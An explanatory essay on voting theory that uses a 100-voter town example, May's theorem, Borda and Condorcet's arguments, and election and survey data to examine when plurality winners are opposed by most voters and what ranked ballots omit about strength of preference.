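# Plurality winners whom most voters oppose, and what ranked ballots leave out about strength of preference

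## One set of ballots, two opposite answers

In plurality voting, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Britain, Canada, India and most of the United States choose their legislators this way. When only two candidates stand, the winner is the one most voters prefer. When three or more stand, someone can win with 40 percent of the vote even if the other 60 percent would have preferred any other candidate. Scholars have argued since the eighteenth century about what the electorate wants in such a case. Their debate helped start social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision.

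A town of 100 voters must elect one official from three candidates, A, B and C. Forty religious voters rank A first, B second and C last. Thirty-five secular voters rank B first, then C, then A. The remaining 25, also secular, rank C first, then B, then A. If each voter names only a first choice, A wins with 40 votes to B's 35 and C's 25, even though 60 voters rank A last.

The strength of this case against A depends on how much the voters care, which the rankings don't show. Suppose someone could assign each voter a utility for each outcome, a number from 0 to 10 for how good that outcome is for the voter. The gaps between one voter's utilities express strength of preference, meaning how much more the voter wants one candidate than another. A candidate's total utility is the sum of all voters' utilities for that candidate, and utilitarians consider the outcome with the highest total the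 best. Here are two sets of utilities that fit the town's rankings exactly.

| Voters | Ranking | Utilities, set I | Utilities, set II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 religious (bloc 1) | A, B, C | A 10, B 8, C 0 | A 10, B 1, C 0 |
| 35 secular (bloc 2) | B, C, A | B 10, C 9, A 0 | B 10, C 9, A 8 |
| 25 secular (bloc 3) | C, B, A | C 10, B 9, A 0 | C 10, B 9, A 8 |
| Total utility | | A 400, B 895, C 565 | A 880, B 615, C 565 |

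In set I, A's 400 points all come from the religious voters. B, whom those voters like nearly as much, gets 320 points from them, plus 350 and 225 from the two secular blocs. Perhaps A wants religious law in the town's schools and B is a moderate whom nearly everyone finds acceptable. Set II fits a different sort of office, perhaps one whose main duty is to run a cemetery that only the religious families use. Those families care a great deal who gets the job, while the secular voters, who still rank A last, would be almost as content with A as with anyone.

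So A is the worst of the three outcomes in one town and the best in the other, and the two towns would hand in identical ballots. Any method that takes only rankings as its input, and leaves nothing to chance, must give both towns the same winner. (The totals assume that one voter's 10 is worth as much as another's, which many economists have denied.)

### What a ballot records

A ballot is whatever the voter hands in. It may carry one name, several names, a full ranking or a grade for each candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* notes that some of these forms carry information that can't be inferred from a ranking, such as the intensity of a preference. A profile is the list of all voters' rankings or of all their utilities. A voting rule is a function that assigns a winner, or a tie, to every possible list of ballots. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority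 Voting*, distinguishes the profile of preferences from the profile of ballots, because voters sometimes have reason to misreport what they want. In the town everyone votes sincerely, so any information lost between the voters' preferences and the result is lost because the ballot can't record it.

A plurality ballot records only a voter's first choice, so the tally of 40, 35 and 25 would be the same if the 35 had ranked B, A, C and the 25 had ranked C, A, B. Every voter would then rank A first or second, but an election clerk with only the tally could not know which of the two electorates had voted.

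In the 1780s, the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda complained that most people believed the candidate with the most votes was the one the voters preferred, which is true with two candidates but can be false with more. He blamed the ballot, because voters who can name only one candidate "cannot give a sufficiently complete account of their opinions". Goodin and List, in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, quote Borda alongside a later example from Peter Fishburn, an American decision theorist. Fishburn imagined 34 voters who rank x, y, z, 33 who rank y, z, x and 33 who rank z, y, x. Plurality elects x, with 34 first places and 66 last places. Option y has 33 first places, 67 second places and no last places. Fishburn thought there was surely a strong case for y if lower preferences are to count for much.

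A ranked ballot would reveal all of this. With three candidates there are six possible rankings, and each shows which candidate the voter prefers in every pair, but not by how much. A religious voter whose utility for B is 8 and one whose utility for B is 1 both write A, B, C. A voter's ranking can be worked out from their utilities, and their plurality vote from their ranking, but neither step works in reverse. Fishburn's case for y therefore has the same weakness as the case against A, because his 66 voters might loathe x or might hardly mind x.

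### May's theorem

With only two options the case for simply counting heads is at its best, and the mathematician Kenneth May gave it an exact form. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that satisfies three conditions:

- Anonymity: if voters exchange ballots with one another the result stays the same, so it matters how many people voted each way and not who they were.
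- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too, so neither option has a built-in advantage.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied and a voter changes sides in its favour, that option wins outright.

May also required every possible combination of votes to produce a definite result, possibly a tie. Later statements of the theorem, such as the one in Holliday and Pacuit's *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023), include this requirement in the definition of a voting method.

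To prove this for the town, suppose that only A and B stand and that each gets 50 votes. If every voter switches sides, the count is still 50 to 50, so anonymity requires the same result as before, while neutrality requires the reverse. Only a tie satisfies both. If one of B's voters then moves to A, making the count 51 to 49, positive responsiveness turns the tie into a win for A, and further defections to A keep A ahead. By neutrality the same holds for B, so the side with more votes always wins, which is majority rule.

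All three conditions are necessary. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, describes rules that break just one of them. If one voter's ballot counts twice, anonymity fails. If one option needs twice as many votes as the other, neutrality fails, though a group may want such a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of a jury that presumes innocence. Under a unanimity rule, where anything short of full agreement is a tie, positive responsiveness fails, because winning over one more voter out of 100 usually doesn't change the result. Democratic theorists have relied heavily on the theorem. Robert Dahl, one of the best known, made it the second of his four justifications for majority rule.

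In May's notation, a vote is 1 for one option, −1 for the other and 0 for indifference. This leaves out strength of preference before any of the theorem's conditions applies, so the theorem cannot show that strength is irrelevant. It shows which rule to use when votes record only a direction. If voters reported utilities instead, electing the candidate with the highest total would also meet all three conditions. It would not matter which voter held which utilities, the rule would treat the candidates equally, and the smallest rise in one voter's utility for a tied candidate would break the tie.

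The two rules can disagree even when C stays out of the race. B then beats A by 60 votes to 40 under both sets of utilities. In set II, B's victory gives 35 voters 2 points each and 25 voters 1 point each, a total gain of 95. The 40 religious voters lose 9 points each, a total of 360, so majority rule picks the option with the lower total utility. In set I, the secular voters gain 575 points in total and the religious voters lose 80, so majority rule picks the option with the higher total. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey worked out the general relation in 2010. If a voter's stake is the difference in utility between the two options, majority rule always gives the highest total when all stakes are equal. When stakes differ, weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's stake gives the highest total. Majority rule therefore works well for a utilitarian when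 stakes are roughly equal, but May's conditions provide no way to check whether they are.

### A third candidate

May hoped that his result would extend to more than two options. He argued that if a group's choice between every pair of options is known, its choice among many can be worked out from those. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory, replied in 1963, in a passage that Hansen reproduces, that this works only if the group's pairwise choices form a consistent order. They may not, since majorities can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Arrow added that with more than two options many methods satisfy May's conditions, including plurality voting and adding up ranks.

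In the town, two methods can then meet the conditions and elect different candidates. The best-known way of adding up ranks is the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below them on each ballot. A gets two points from each of the 40 religious voters and none from anyone else, for a total of 80. C gets 85. B gets 40 points from the religious voters, 70 from the group of 35 and 25 from the group of 25, so B wins with 135. Plurality elects A from the same rankings. Both methods treat voters alike and candidates alike, and under both, a tied candidate wins outright if some voter moves that candidate from last place to first.

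That last phrase can be read in more than one way. With two options, a voter can change sides in only one way, but with three, a voter might also move A from last place to second. That move changes A's Borda score but not its plurality score, so someone who wants a voting rule to respond to every change of mind could reject plurality for this reason. Holliday and Pacuit use the weaker version, which covers only moves from last place to first, and plurality satisfies it.

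Goodin and List defend plurality by holding the ballot fixed at a single name. They restate May's conditions for any number of options and prove that plurality is then the only rule that satisfies them. A voter can't move A from third place to second on a one-name ballot, so the difficulty about responsiveness doesn't arise. The town clerk who has only the figures 40, 35 and 25 has no fair ground for declaring anyone but A elected. Goodin and List do not defend the one-name ballot itself. They also prove that when voters may tick as many names as they like, the conditions, with a slightly stronger form of anonymity, are met only by the rule that elects the candidate with the most ticks. Much the same standards of fairness therefore support different rules on different ballots, which leaves open what voters should be allowed to write down.

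When voters rank the candidates, one can also add conditions until only one method satisfies them all. Holliday and Pacuit add two main ones. First, an extra voter who ranks the winner first should not make that winner lose. Second, if a candidate would win without a newcomer in the race and would beat the newcomer head-to-head, the two should not both lose when the newcomer runs. Plurality violates the second condition in the town. B beats A when C doesn't run and would also beat C head-to-head, but A wins when C runs. For three candidates, these two conditions, May's conditions and some technical ones leave only Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest. In the town that is B, who has no defeats. Holliday and Pacuit grant that other lists of conditions single out the Borda count, plurality or other methods, and they leave open which list is right.

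### Which majority, and whether heads are enough

May's theorem leaves open two questions that arguments about unpopular winners often conflate. The first is which majority counts. No candidate in the town is the first choice of more than half the voters. Sixty voters prefer B to A and 75 prefer B to C, and these groups are different but overlap. Miller observes that it is safe to speak of "the majority" as one identifiable group only when a single issue offers exactly two options. With three candidates, someone has to decide which of several majorities should prevail, or whether the largest minority may. That dispute is about how to read rankings, and the two sets of utilities don't affect it because they produce the same rankings.

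The other question is whether it is enough to count how many voters prefer each candidate, without measuring how strongly. It arises with two candidates as well as three, and a better way of reading rankings would not remove it. Suppose the town replaced plurality with a method that elects B. Total utility would rise from 400 to 895 under the utilities of set I, but fall from 880 to 615 under those of set II.

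## How a majority can oppose the winner

The claim that most voters opposed the winner can mean at least four things, and some are much more damaging than others. Suppose that n voters each rank all the candidates, without ties, and that candidate x wins. From weakest to strongest, the possible meanings are:

- Most voters chose someone else: fewer than n/2 voters rank x first.
- A majority prefers one particular rival: there is a candidate y whom more than n/2 voters rank above x.
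- The winner is the Condorcet loser: for every other candidate y, more than n/2 voters rank y above x.
- The winner is an absolute majority loser: more than n/2 voters rank x last.

Each claim implies the ones above it. Anyone who ranks x last ranks every other candidate above x. If more than half of the voters rank x last, x therefore loses to every rival, which makes x the Condorcet loser, and so x also loses to at least one rival. If a majority ranks some rival y above x, those voters have not ranked x first, so most voters chose someone else. *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures* (Felsenthal, 2010) accordingly lists the election of an absolute majority loser as a special case of the election of a Condorcet loser.

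None of these implications holds in reverse. If the town elected B, 65 voters would have had a different first choice, but no majority would prefer A or C to B. *Condorcet Voting* (Foley and Maskin, 2025) has an example of a winner who loses to only one rival. In it, 45 percent of voters rank Red, Purple, Blue, 25 percent rank Purple, Red, Blue, and 30 percent rank Blue, Purple, Red. Red has the most first choices and would beat Blue by 70 to 30, but 55 percent prefer Purple to Red. Finally, suppose that in the town five of B's supporters and eight of C's moved A from last place to second. A would still lose to B by 48 to 52 and to C by 45 to 55, but only 47 voters would rank A last.

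With the town's original rankings, all four claims are true of A:

| Count | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| A against B | 40 | 60 | |
| A against C | 40 | | 60 |
| B against C | | 75 | 25 |
| Instant-runoff, final round | 40 | 60 | removed |

B beats both rivals, so it is the Condorcet winner. The last row gives the result of instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers that candidate's ballots to their next choice. C is eliminated first, all 25 of its ballots transfer to B, and B wins.

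Plurality ballots alone can establish only the weakest claim. The only voters who certainly prefer a given rival to the winner are those who voted for that rival, and they can't outnumber the winner's own voters, so they are never a majority. But if the ballots show that more than half of the voters put x first, then no majority prefers anyone else.

### How votes split

A wins the town's plurality election because the secular voters divide their votes. If only A and B stand, B wins by 60 to 40. When C enters the race, 25 of B's voters switch to C, leaving B with 35 votes, and A wins with the same 40. All 60 still prefer B to A, but the 25 who vote for C can't show that preference on a ballot with room for only one name.

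A spoiler is a losing candidate whose presence changes the winner. C is a spoiler for B, and B is also a spoiler for C, since C would beat A by 60 to 40 if B withdrew. The secular voters might therefore all agree that one of the two should withdraw but disagree about which. They could also defeat A with both candidates still running, since B would win by 41 to 40 if six of C's supporters voted for B instead.

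Vote splitting lets a minority's candidate win only if the majority's votes divide fairly evenly. With 60 secular votes against 40 religious ones, A wins outright only if neither secular candidate gets more than 39, so A would lose if the secular votes divided 45 to 15. With more candidates splitting the majority's votes, A could win with a smaller share. If k equally popular candidates share the votes of one side, the other side's only candidate needs just over 1/(k + 1) of all the votes to win, or just over a quarter when k is three.

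Foley and Maskin use their electorate to argue that a spoiler's effect on the result is a fault in the voting rule. Suppose the 30 percent who rank Blue first instead ranked Purple first, Red second and Blue last. Purple would then be the first choice of 55 percent and should obviously win. But every voter would still rank Purple and Red in the same order as before, so Foley and Maskin conclude that if Red shouldn't win in the new electorate, Red shouldn't have won in the old one. They assume that the choice between the two candidates with a claim to win should not depend on how voters rank a candidate without one. No reasonable rule can fully satisfy this condition in every election, for a reason that Condorcet discovered in the 1780s.

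### Borda and Condorcet

Borda presented his criticism of plurality to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770, and the Academy printed it in 1784. In *On elections by ballot*, he supposes that 21 people vote and that A gets eight votes, B seven and C six. The 13 who didn't vote for A all prefer both B and C to A. A therefore wins the election but would lose to either rival by 13 to 8 in a two-way vote. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and then lose to a third who is weaker than either.

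Borda later filled in the rest of the rankings. One voter ranks A, B, C, seven rank A, C, B, seven rank B, C, A and six rank C, B, A. C then beats B by 13 to 8 as well, so C would have beaten each rival head to head despite getting the fewest votes, and the plurality order is the exact reverse of the majority order. Diss and Tlidi (2016) distinguish two versions of the paradox in *Another perspective on Borda’s paradox*. In the strong paradox the Condorcet loser comes first, and in the strict paradox the Condorcet winner also comes last. The town example is a strong paradox but not a strict one, because B, the Condorcet winner, comes second.

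Borda's remedy was the Borda count, which here gives A 16 points, B 21 and C 26. He also proved that this score equals the number of votes a candidate would receive in all the head-to-head contests added together, so A's 16 is eight votes against B plus eight against C. He then asked how many first-place votes would guarantee that the plurality winner also wins his count. With three candidates the answer is more than two-thirds, and with four it is more than three-quarters. If there are at least as many candidates as voters, only unanimity will do, and Borda remarked that this would justify the practice of a northern nation in electing its king. (The Academy's summary names Poland.)

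These thresholds are surprisingly high, because under Borda's method a majority's first choice can lose. Suppose 51 voters rank A, B, C and 49 rank B, C, A. With two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, A gets 102 points and B gets 149.

The Marquis de Condorcet, the Academy's permanent secretary, had arranged for Borda's paper to be published, and in 1785 he gave his own answer. *The French Connection* (Barnett, 2021) translates the main passages. Condorcet agreed that plurality was defective and offered a similar example, in which 60 voters give A 23 votes, B 19 and C 18. Head to head, A would lose to B by 35 to 25 and to C by 37 to 23, while C would beat B by 41 to 19. He proposed collecting full rankings, working out who would win each head-to-head contest, and electing the candidate who beats all the others. Unlike Borda, who had added up the votes from these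 contests, Condorcet used them only to determine each winner.

The difference can change the winner. In another of Condorcet's examples, 81 voters choose among three candidates. A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, but B wins the Borda count by 109 points to 101. A has 31 first places and 39 second places, while B has 39 and 31, so B finishes ahead of A on any scale that gives more points for a first place than for a second. Condorcet took this as an objection to Borda's method. Someone who thinks Borda points reflect strength of preference might draw the opposite conclusion, since A's majority over B is a single vote. In the town, both remedies elect B.

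### Methods that can elect a Condorcet loser

A method that ends in a final between two candidates can't produce Borda's paradox. A Condorcet loser can't win in an early round with more than half of the first choices, because a candidate with that many would beat every rival head to head. The Condorcet loser could therefore win only in the final, where more than half of the voters prefer the opponent, whoever it is. This proof applies to instant-runoff voting and, if voters don't change their minds between rounds, to the two-round elections used in France.

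Many other methods award a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. With three candidates, every such scoring rule amounts to giving one point for a first place, s points for a second place and none for a last place, with s between zero and one. Under plurality s is zero, and under the Borda count it is one half. Fishburn and Gehrlein (1976), in *Borda's rule, positional voting, and Condorcet's simple majority principle*, proved that the Borda count is the only scoring rule that never elects a Condorcet loser.

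The Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest. Borda observed that a candidate's score can be calculated by adding up their votes in these contests. A Condorcet loser gets fewer than half of the votes in each one, so their total is below the average candidate's and someone else must finish ahead.

The other half of the theorem requires, for every other value of s, an election that a Condorcet loser wins. The town is an example for small values, since A scores 40 and B scores 35 + 65s, so A wins whenever a second place is worth less than one-thirteenth of a first place. For values above one half, *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (Doi and Nakamura, 2026) uses a different electorate, in which ten voters rank y, x, z, ten rank z, x, y and one ranks y, z, x. Candidate x loses to each rival by 11 to 10. But if a second place is worth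 0.6 points, x scores 12, y scores 11 and z scores 10.6, so x wins without being anyone's first choice. Doi and Nakamura also proved that, apart from the Borda count, no scoring rule is safer than another in every election. Even a rule very close to Borda's sometimes elects a Condorcet loser where plurality would not, although rules closer to Borda's do so less often on average.

Barberà and Bossert (2023), in *Intermediate Condorcet Winners and Losers*, describe the principle that a Condorcet loser should never win as essentially universally accepted. Such a winner is hard to defend from the rankings alone. But in the town where the official runs the religious families' cemetery, A is the Condorcet loser and has the highest total utility. So the principle is less secure than its popularity suggests, unless strength of preference shouldn't count or differs little between voters.

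### A majority against someone and for no one

The 60 secular voters agree that A is the worst candidate but disagree about who is best, so the majority that opposes A does not share a first choice.

Sometimes a majority prefers each rival to the winner, but these majorities barely overlap. In the 21-voter example above, 11 voters prefer y to x and 11 prefer z to x, but only one voter belongs to both groups. The other 20 each prefer x to one of the rivals.

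In a majority cycle, every candidate has a rival whom most voters prefer. Suppose one voter ranks x, y, z, another ranks y, z, x and a third ranks z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. So a voting rule can't always avoid electing someone to whom a majority prefers a particular rival, though it can always avoid electing a Condorcet loser, since an election has at most one. The complaint that most voters preferred a particular rival is therefore serious in the town, where no such majority opposes B, but in a cycle it applies to every possible winner.

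Cycles also explain why spoilers can occur under any rule that follows the majority when only two candidates stand. Suppose x wins the three-voter election. Without y in the race, z would beat x by two votes to one, so y is a spoiler. The same argument works whichever candidate wins.

Condorcet found cycles himself. In one example that Barnett translates, 60 voters prefer A to B by 33 to 27, B to C by 42 to 18 and C to A by 35 to 25. Condorcet proposed discarding the result with the smallest majority, here A's victory over B. B still beats C and C still beats A, so B wins. The proposal made particular sense to Condorcet because he thought of votes as judgments about which candidate would best serve the common good. On that view, a narrow majority is weak evidence, so it is the natural one to discard. If votes instead express what people want, the 33 voters who prefer A to B aren't mistaken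 about anything, and it is less obvious why their majority should be discarded.

Even so, the sizes of the majorities can help to choose a winner within a cycle. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) gives an example with 19 voters. Six rank the candidates A, B, C, eight rank them B, C, A, four rank them C, A, B and one ranks them C, B, A. Instant-runoff removes C and elects A over B by 10 to 9, although 13 of the 19 voters prefer C to A. A also has the most last places and the lowest Borda score. Minimax would choose B, because B's worst defeat is by one vote, the smallest of the three candidates' worst defeats.

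Minimax can elect a Condorcet loser when there are four or more candidates. For example, nine voters can rank four candidates so that three of them beat one another in a cycle, each time by 6 to 3, while all three beat the fourth by 5 to 4. Minimax then elects the fourth candidate, whose worst defeat is the smallest.

The economist Duncan Black found a condition that rules out cycles. Suppose the candidates stand on a line, say from left to right, and every voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. If the number of voters is odd, so that ties can't occur, the favourite of the median voter, the one in the middle of the electorate, beats each of the others head to head. Any rival stands on one side of that candidate, and the median voter and everyone on the other side vote against the rival. The town fits on such a line in the order A,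 B, C, and the two middle voters, numbers 50 and 51 from A's end, both rank B first. Cycles seem to be rare in real elections, though the political scientist William Riker made their possibility central to his case against the idea of a popular will.

### The center squeeze

Instant-runoff elects B in the town, but only because B has more first choices than C. Suppose that 12 of B's 35 supporters switch the two secular candidates and rank C, B, A. The first choices become A 40, C 37 and B 23. B is eliminated, those 23 ballots pass to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Yet head to head, B would still beat A by 60 to 40 and C by 63 to 37. The 40 religious voters, who rank B second, get their last choice. Their ballots stay with A until the end, so instant-runoff never counts their preference for B over C.

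In a center squeeze, a candidate in the middle loses first choices to rivals on both sides and is eliminated before votes from either side can transfer. The candidate may be nearly everyone's second choice, but second choices count only after a voter's first choice is eliminated. In Foley and Maskin's electorate, instant-runoff voting eliminates Purple, who has 25 percent of the first choices, and elects Red over Blue, even though Purple would beat either of them one-on-one.

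Something similar happened in August 2022, in a special election for Alaska's only seat in the US House of Representatives. By Foley and Maskin's rounded figures, the Democrat Mary Peltola had 41 percent of the first choices, the Republican Sarah Palin had 31 percent, and Nick Begich, a more moderate Republican, had 28 percent. Begich was eliminated first, and Peltola then beat Palin by 49 percent to 45, with the remaining ballots ranking neither. On the same ballots, Begich ranked ahead of Peltola by 46 percent to 43 and ahead of Palin by 53.5 to 33.5. His 46 percent against Peltola was not a majority of all voters, because another 11 percent ranked only Palin. He was still the Condorcet winner under the usual definition, which Barberà and Bossert also use, because it compares only the voters who express a preference between the two candidates.

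The squeeze has limits. *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) proves that, for some distributions of voters along a line, instant-runoff must elect a candidate from a certain middle stretch if one runs. Under plurality, almost any candidate can win if the right rivals join the race. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared instant-runoff with methods that elect the Condorcet winner in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*. They found that much of the Condorcet methods' advantage in electing moderates comes from assuming that everyone ranks every candidate. When they simulated American elections in which many voters ranked only some of the candidates, the two approaches elected about equally moderate winners.

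Some people also defend eliminating such candidates on principle. In the 2009 race for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, instant-runoff elected the Progressive Bob Kiss, although the Democrat Andy Montroll would have beaten each rival head-to-head. Slatky's *Why the Condorcet criterion is less important than it seems*, published by FairVote, an American group that campaigns for instant-runoff, uses this election to answer the method's critics. Defenders commonly argue that a candidate with few first choices has too little support to govern, because officials need people who will campaign for them and defend unpopular decisions, and that voters may rank a candidate second without knowing much about them. Foley and Maskin reply that a compromise is better than either of two opposing extremes, and that a compromise candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival should win.

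An extreme case shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose 49 voters rank A, B, C, 48 rank C, B, A and only three rank B first. B would beat A by 51 to 49 and C by 52 to 48. Suppose also that each voter gives their first choice a utility of 10 and their last choice 0. If the 97 voters who rank B second give B a 9, B's total is 903, and neither rival can reach 520. If they give B a 1, B's total is 127, and both rivals have at least 480. The rankings are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether B is a welcome compromise or a candidate whom almost nobody wants.

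## How often most voters oppose the winner

Vote totals are enough to check the weakest of the four claims, that most voters chose someone else. For the United States, the fullest recent counts come from FairVote, which campaigns for instant-runoff voting. Huang and Otis (2026), in *Fewest votes wins*, tracked every Democratic and Republican primary for Congress and statewide office in 2026. They found 125 candidates who won a nomination with less than half of the vote, 79 percent more than in 2024 and the most since FairVote began counting in 2018. (Mantell's *FairVote news update* (2026), a FairVote newsletter of the same day, gives 128.) Ninety-three of the 125 were running for the House of Representatives. The 38 states where a candidate can win a primary without a majority have 288 House districts, so the two parties held at most 576 House primaries there, and at least 16 percent of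 them produced a nominee without a majority.

Two of these nominees, the Florida Republican Jim Schwartzel and the Illinois Democrat Daniel Biss, won with 29 percent. Both ran in districts so safe for their party that the primary all but decides who goes to Congress. Open seats attract many candidates, and for 21 of the 39 House and Senate members retiring in these states, the party's nominee to succeed them won less than half of the primary vote.

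General elections end this way less often, because most have only two serious candidates. *Plurality wins in the 2026 midterms* (Buskey, Otis and Hutchinson, 2026) lists two senators, 17 of the 435 House members and the governor of Tennessee as plurality winners. Whether a winner belongs on such a list can depend on whether blank ballots are counted. An unofficial tally from outside FairVote, The Green Papers' *2026 Contests Where No Candidate Received a Majority*, gives the Republican Nicholas LaLota 49.97 percent in New York's first district, but its total includes nearly 6,700 blank ballots. Without them, LaLota has 51 percent.

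None of these figures shows that a majority preferred another candidate to the winner. The last column of this table uses the vote counts that Buskey and colleagues give to show how one-sidedly the third candidate's voters would have to favor the runner-up for the runner-up to beat the winner head to head. The calculation assumes that all of these voters prefer one of the top two to the other, and it leaves out candidates who finished below third.

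| Race, November 2026 | Winner | Runner-up | Third candidate | Share of the third candidate's voters that the runner-up needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana, Senate | Alme (Republican) 48.2% | Bodnar (independent) 37.7% | Bankhead (Democrat) 12.3% | 93% |
| Mississippi, Senate | Colom (Democrat) 49.4% | Hyde-Smith (Republican) 48.5% | Pinkins (independent) 2.1% | 70% |
| Colorado, House district 4 | Laubacher (Democrat) 48.8% | Boebert (Republican) 47.9% | Mangeris (Libertarian) 3.3% | 64% |
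| Tennessee, governor | Blackburn (Republican) 45.5% | Green (Democrat) 43.0% | Hatley (independent) 9.3% | 63% |
| North Carolina, House district 5 | Hubbard (Democrat) 48.7% | Foxx (Republican) 48.6% | Luffman (Libertarian) 2.6% | 52% |

In North Carolina, if the Libertarian's voters leaned slightly Republican, then most voters preferred the losing Republican to the winner. Buskey and colleagues suggest that in Montana the Democrat may have been the spoiler for Bodnar, a popular independent. That requires about 93 percent of her voters to have preferred Bodnar to the winner, Alme, which is plausible for Democrats but can't be confirmed from the vote count. For Alme to have been the Condorcet loser, who loses to every rival head to head, about 98 percent of Bodnar's voters would also have had to prefer the Democrat to Alme, which seems much less likely for supporters of an independent.

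### What random voters would do

When theorists don't have voters' rankings, they have often assumed how those rankings are distributed. In *On the Likelihood of the Borda Effect*, Kamwa (2019) calculated results for plurality with three candidates and a very large electorate under the two most common assumptions. The "impartial culture" assumes that each voter picks one of the six possible rankings at random, with equal probability. The "impartial anonymous culture" assumes that every way of dividing the electorate among the six rankings is equally likely. Under the first assumption, plurality elects the Condorcet loser in 3.4 percent of elections, and a majority prefers at least one rival to the winner in 34 percent. Under the second, the figures are 2.8 percent and 20 percent.

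The figures are lower under the impartial anonymous culture partly because one candidate gets more than half of the first choices in 9 out of 16 of its elections, and then no majority can prefer anyone else. In the remaining elections, which are the kind on FairVote's lists, the plurality winner is the Condorcet loser about 6 percent of the time and loses head-to-head to some rival about 46 percent of the time. Under the impartial culture, where voters rank the candidates as if by rolling dice, a candidate practically never gets more than half of the first choices. With a million voters, each candidate would usually get within a tenth of a percentage point of one-third, and every head-to-head contest would be nearly tied. The impartial culture therefore describes near-perfect three-way ties between candidates about whom the voters have no shared opinions.

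Real voters share many opinions, which makes some paradoxes much rarer, so Brandt, Geist and Strobel (2016), in *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes*, treat both random models as worst-case estimates. They calculate that about 16 percent of large electorates choosing among four candidates would have no Condorcet winner under the impartial anonymous culture. Only about 55,000, or half a percent, of the roughly 11 million four-way contests that other researchers had built from people's Netflix film ratings had no Condorcet winner. Their results also suggest that Minimax's ability to elect a Condorcet loser hardly matters in practice. The chance of this happening is about 0.06 percent in a large four-candidate electorate under the same model, and they found no case in their real data.

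For plurality, though, the random models may not be the worst case. Brandt and colleagues also examined 314 sets of complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of real preference data of many kinds, and plurality would have chosen the Condorcet loser in 12 of them (3.8 percent). That is slightly above both of Kamwa's figures, although the comparison is loose because these sets aren't all three-way contests. Shared opinions can cause this paradox as well as prevent it. A hundred voters ranking three candidates at random would almost never include 60 who put the same one last, but a town where a religious minority backs one candidate and the secular majority splits between two others easily could.

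The milder condition, that a majority prefers some rival to the winner, was less common in an early study of British elections than in a model of random voting. According to Kamwa, Colman and Pountney (1978) combined the results of the 1966 general election with survey data on how voters ranked the parties. Among 261 constituencies with three candidates, they found 15, just under 6 percent, in which a majority preferred at least one loser to the winner. They calculated a rate of about 30 percent for an electorate of 301 voters who rank the candidates at random. Part of the gap must come from seats where the winner took more than half of the vote, which almost never happens in the random model.

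### Rankings inferred from surveys

The largest body of evidence on real electorates comes from interviews. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, used national surveys from after 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections held in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. An average of about 1,730 people per election rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned these ratings into rankings, so someone who gave B a 4, A a 2 and C a 1 ranks B first, A second and C third. They treated equal ratings as indifference and ranked any party a person hadn't rated below all those the person had rated. For every pair of parties, they counted how many people preferred each one to the other.

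This procedure discards strength of preference, so the study is evidence about majorities, not total utility, even though it started from something like utilities.

Barbaro and Kurella found no majority cycle at the top of any of the 212 parliamentary elections. They found one among the presidential elections, in Peru in 2011, but it disappeared when they reweighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups. To check whether other samples of voters might have produced cycles, they redrew each sample 10,000 times from its own respondents. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the redrawn samples had a cycle. Adding random noise to each rating, up to a tenth of the scale in either direction, made little difference. Cycles were rare even among losing parties, appearing in only five of about 8,000 groups of three.

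The Dutch election of 2017 helps explain why. In a sample of 938 people, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also beat GroenLinks. Reversing both close results would have created a cycle. The margins were only 15 and 8, but the only ranking that pushes both results in the required direction is GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. That ranking puts the centrist party below the parties on either side of it, and only about 5 percent of the sample chose it. Duncan Black's condition prevents cycles by requiring everyone to fit on a left-right line, but it is usually enough that few people rank the middle option last.

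Other studies mostly agree that cycles are rare. Lachat and Laslier (2024) compared the outcomes of different electoral systems and also found almost no cycles in party elections. Barbaro and Kurella took their method of converting ratings from that study. Desai and Kalandrakis (2025), which Barbaro and Kurella cite, covered 196 parliamentary elections and found that in most of them no party strictly beat every rival, though each had at least one party that no rival beat. Barbaro and Kurella name two national elections for which earlier researchers found a likely cycle, Denmark's in 1994 and the American presidential election of 2016. They can't test the American case with their own data, because survey respondents were asked to rate only two candidates.

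If cycles are this rare, a winner whom a majority would have traded for a particular rival can seldom be excused on the ground that every possible winner had the same problem. Usually some candidate would have beaten all the others. Barbaro and Kurella checked how often that candidate or party came first, and how often it took office:

| | Parliaments, plurality (26 elections) | Parliaments, proportional (135) | Parliaments, mixed (51) | Presidents (41) |
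|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner comes first | 68% | 61% | 82% | 79% |
| Condorcet winner becomes prime minister or president | 88% | 66% | 73% | 78% |
| Condorcet winner is in the government | 92% | 89% | 98% | |
| Condorcet loser is in the government or is president | 0% | 13% | 6% | 2% |

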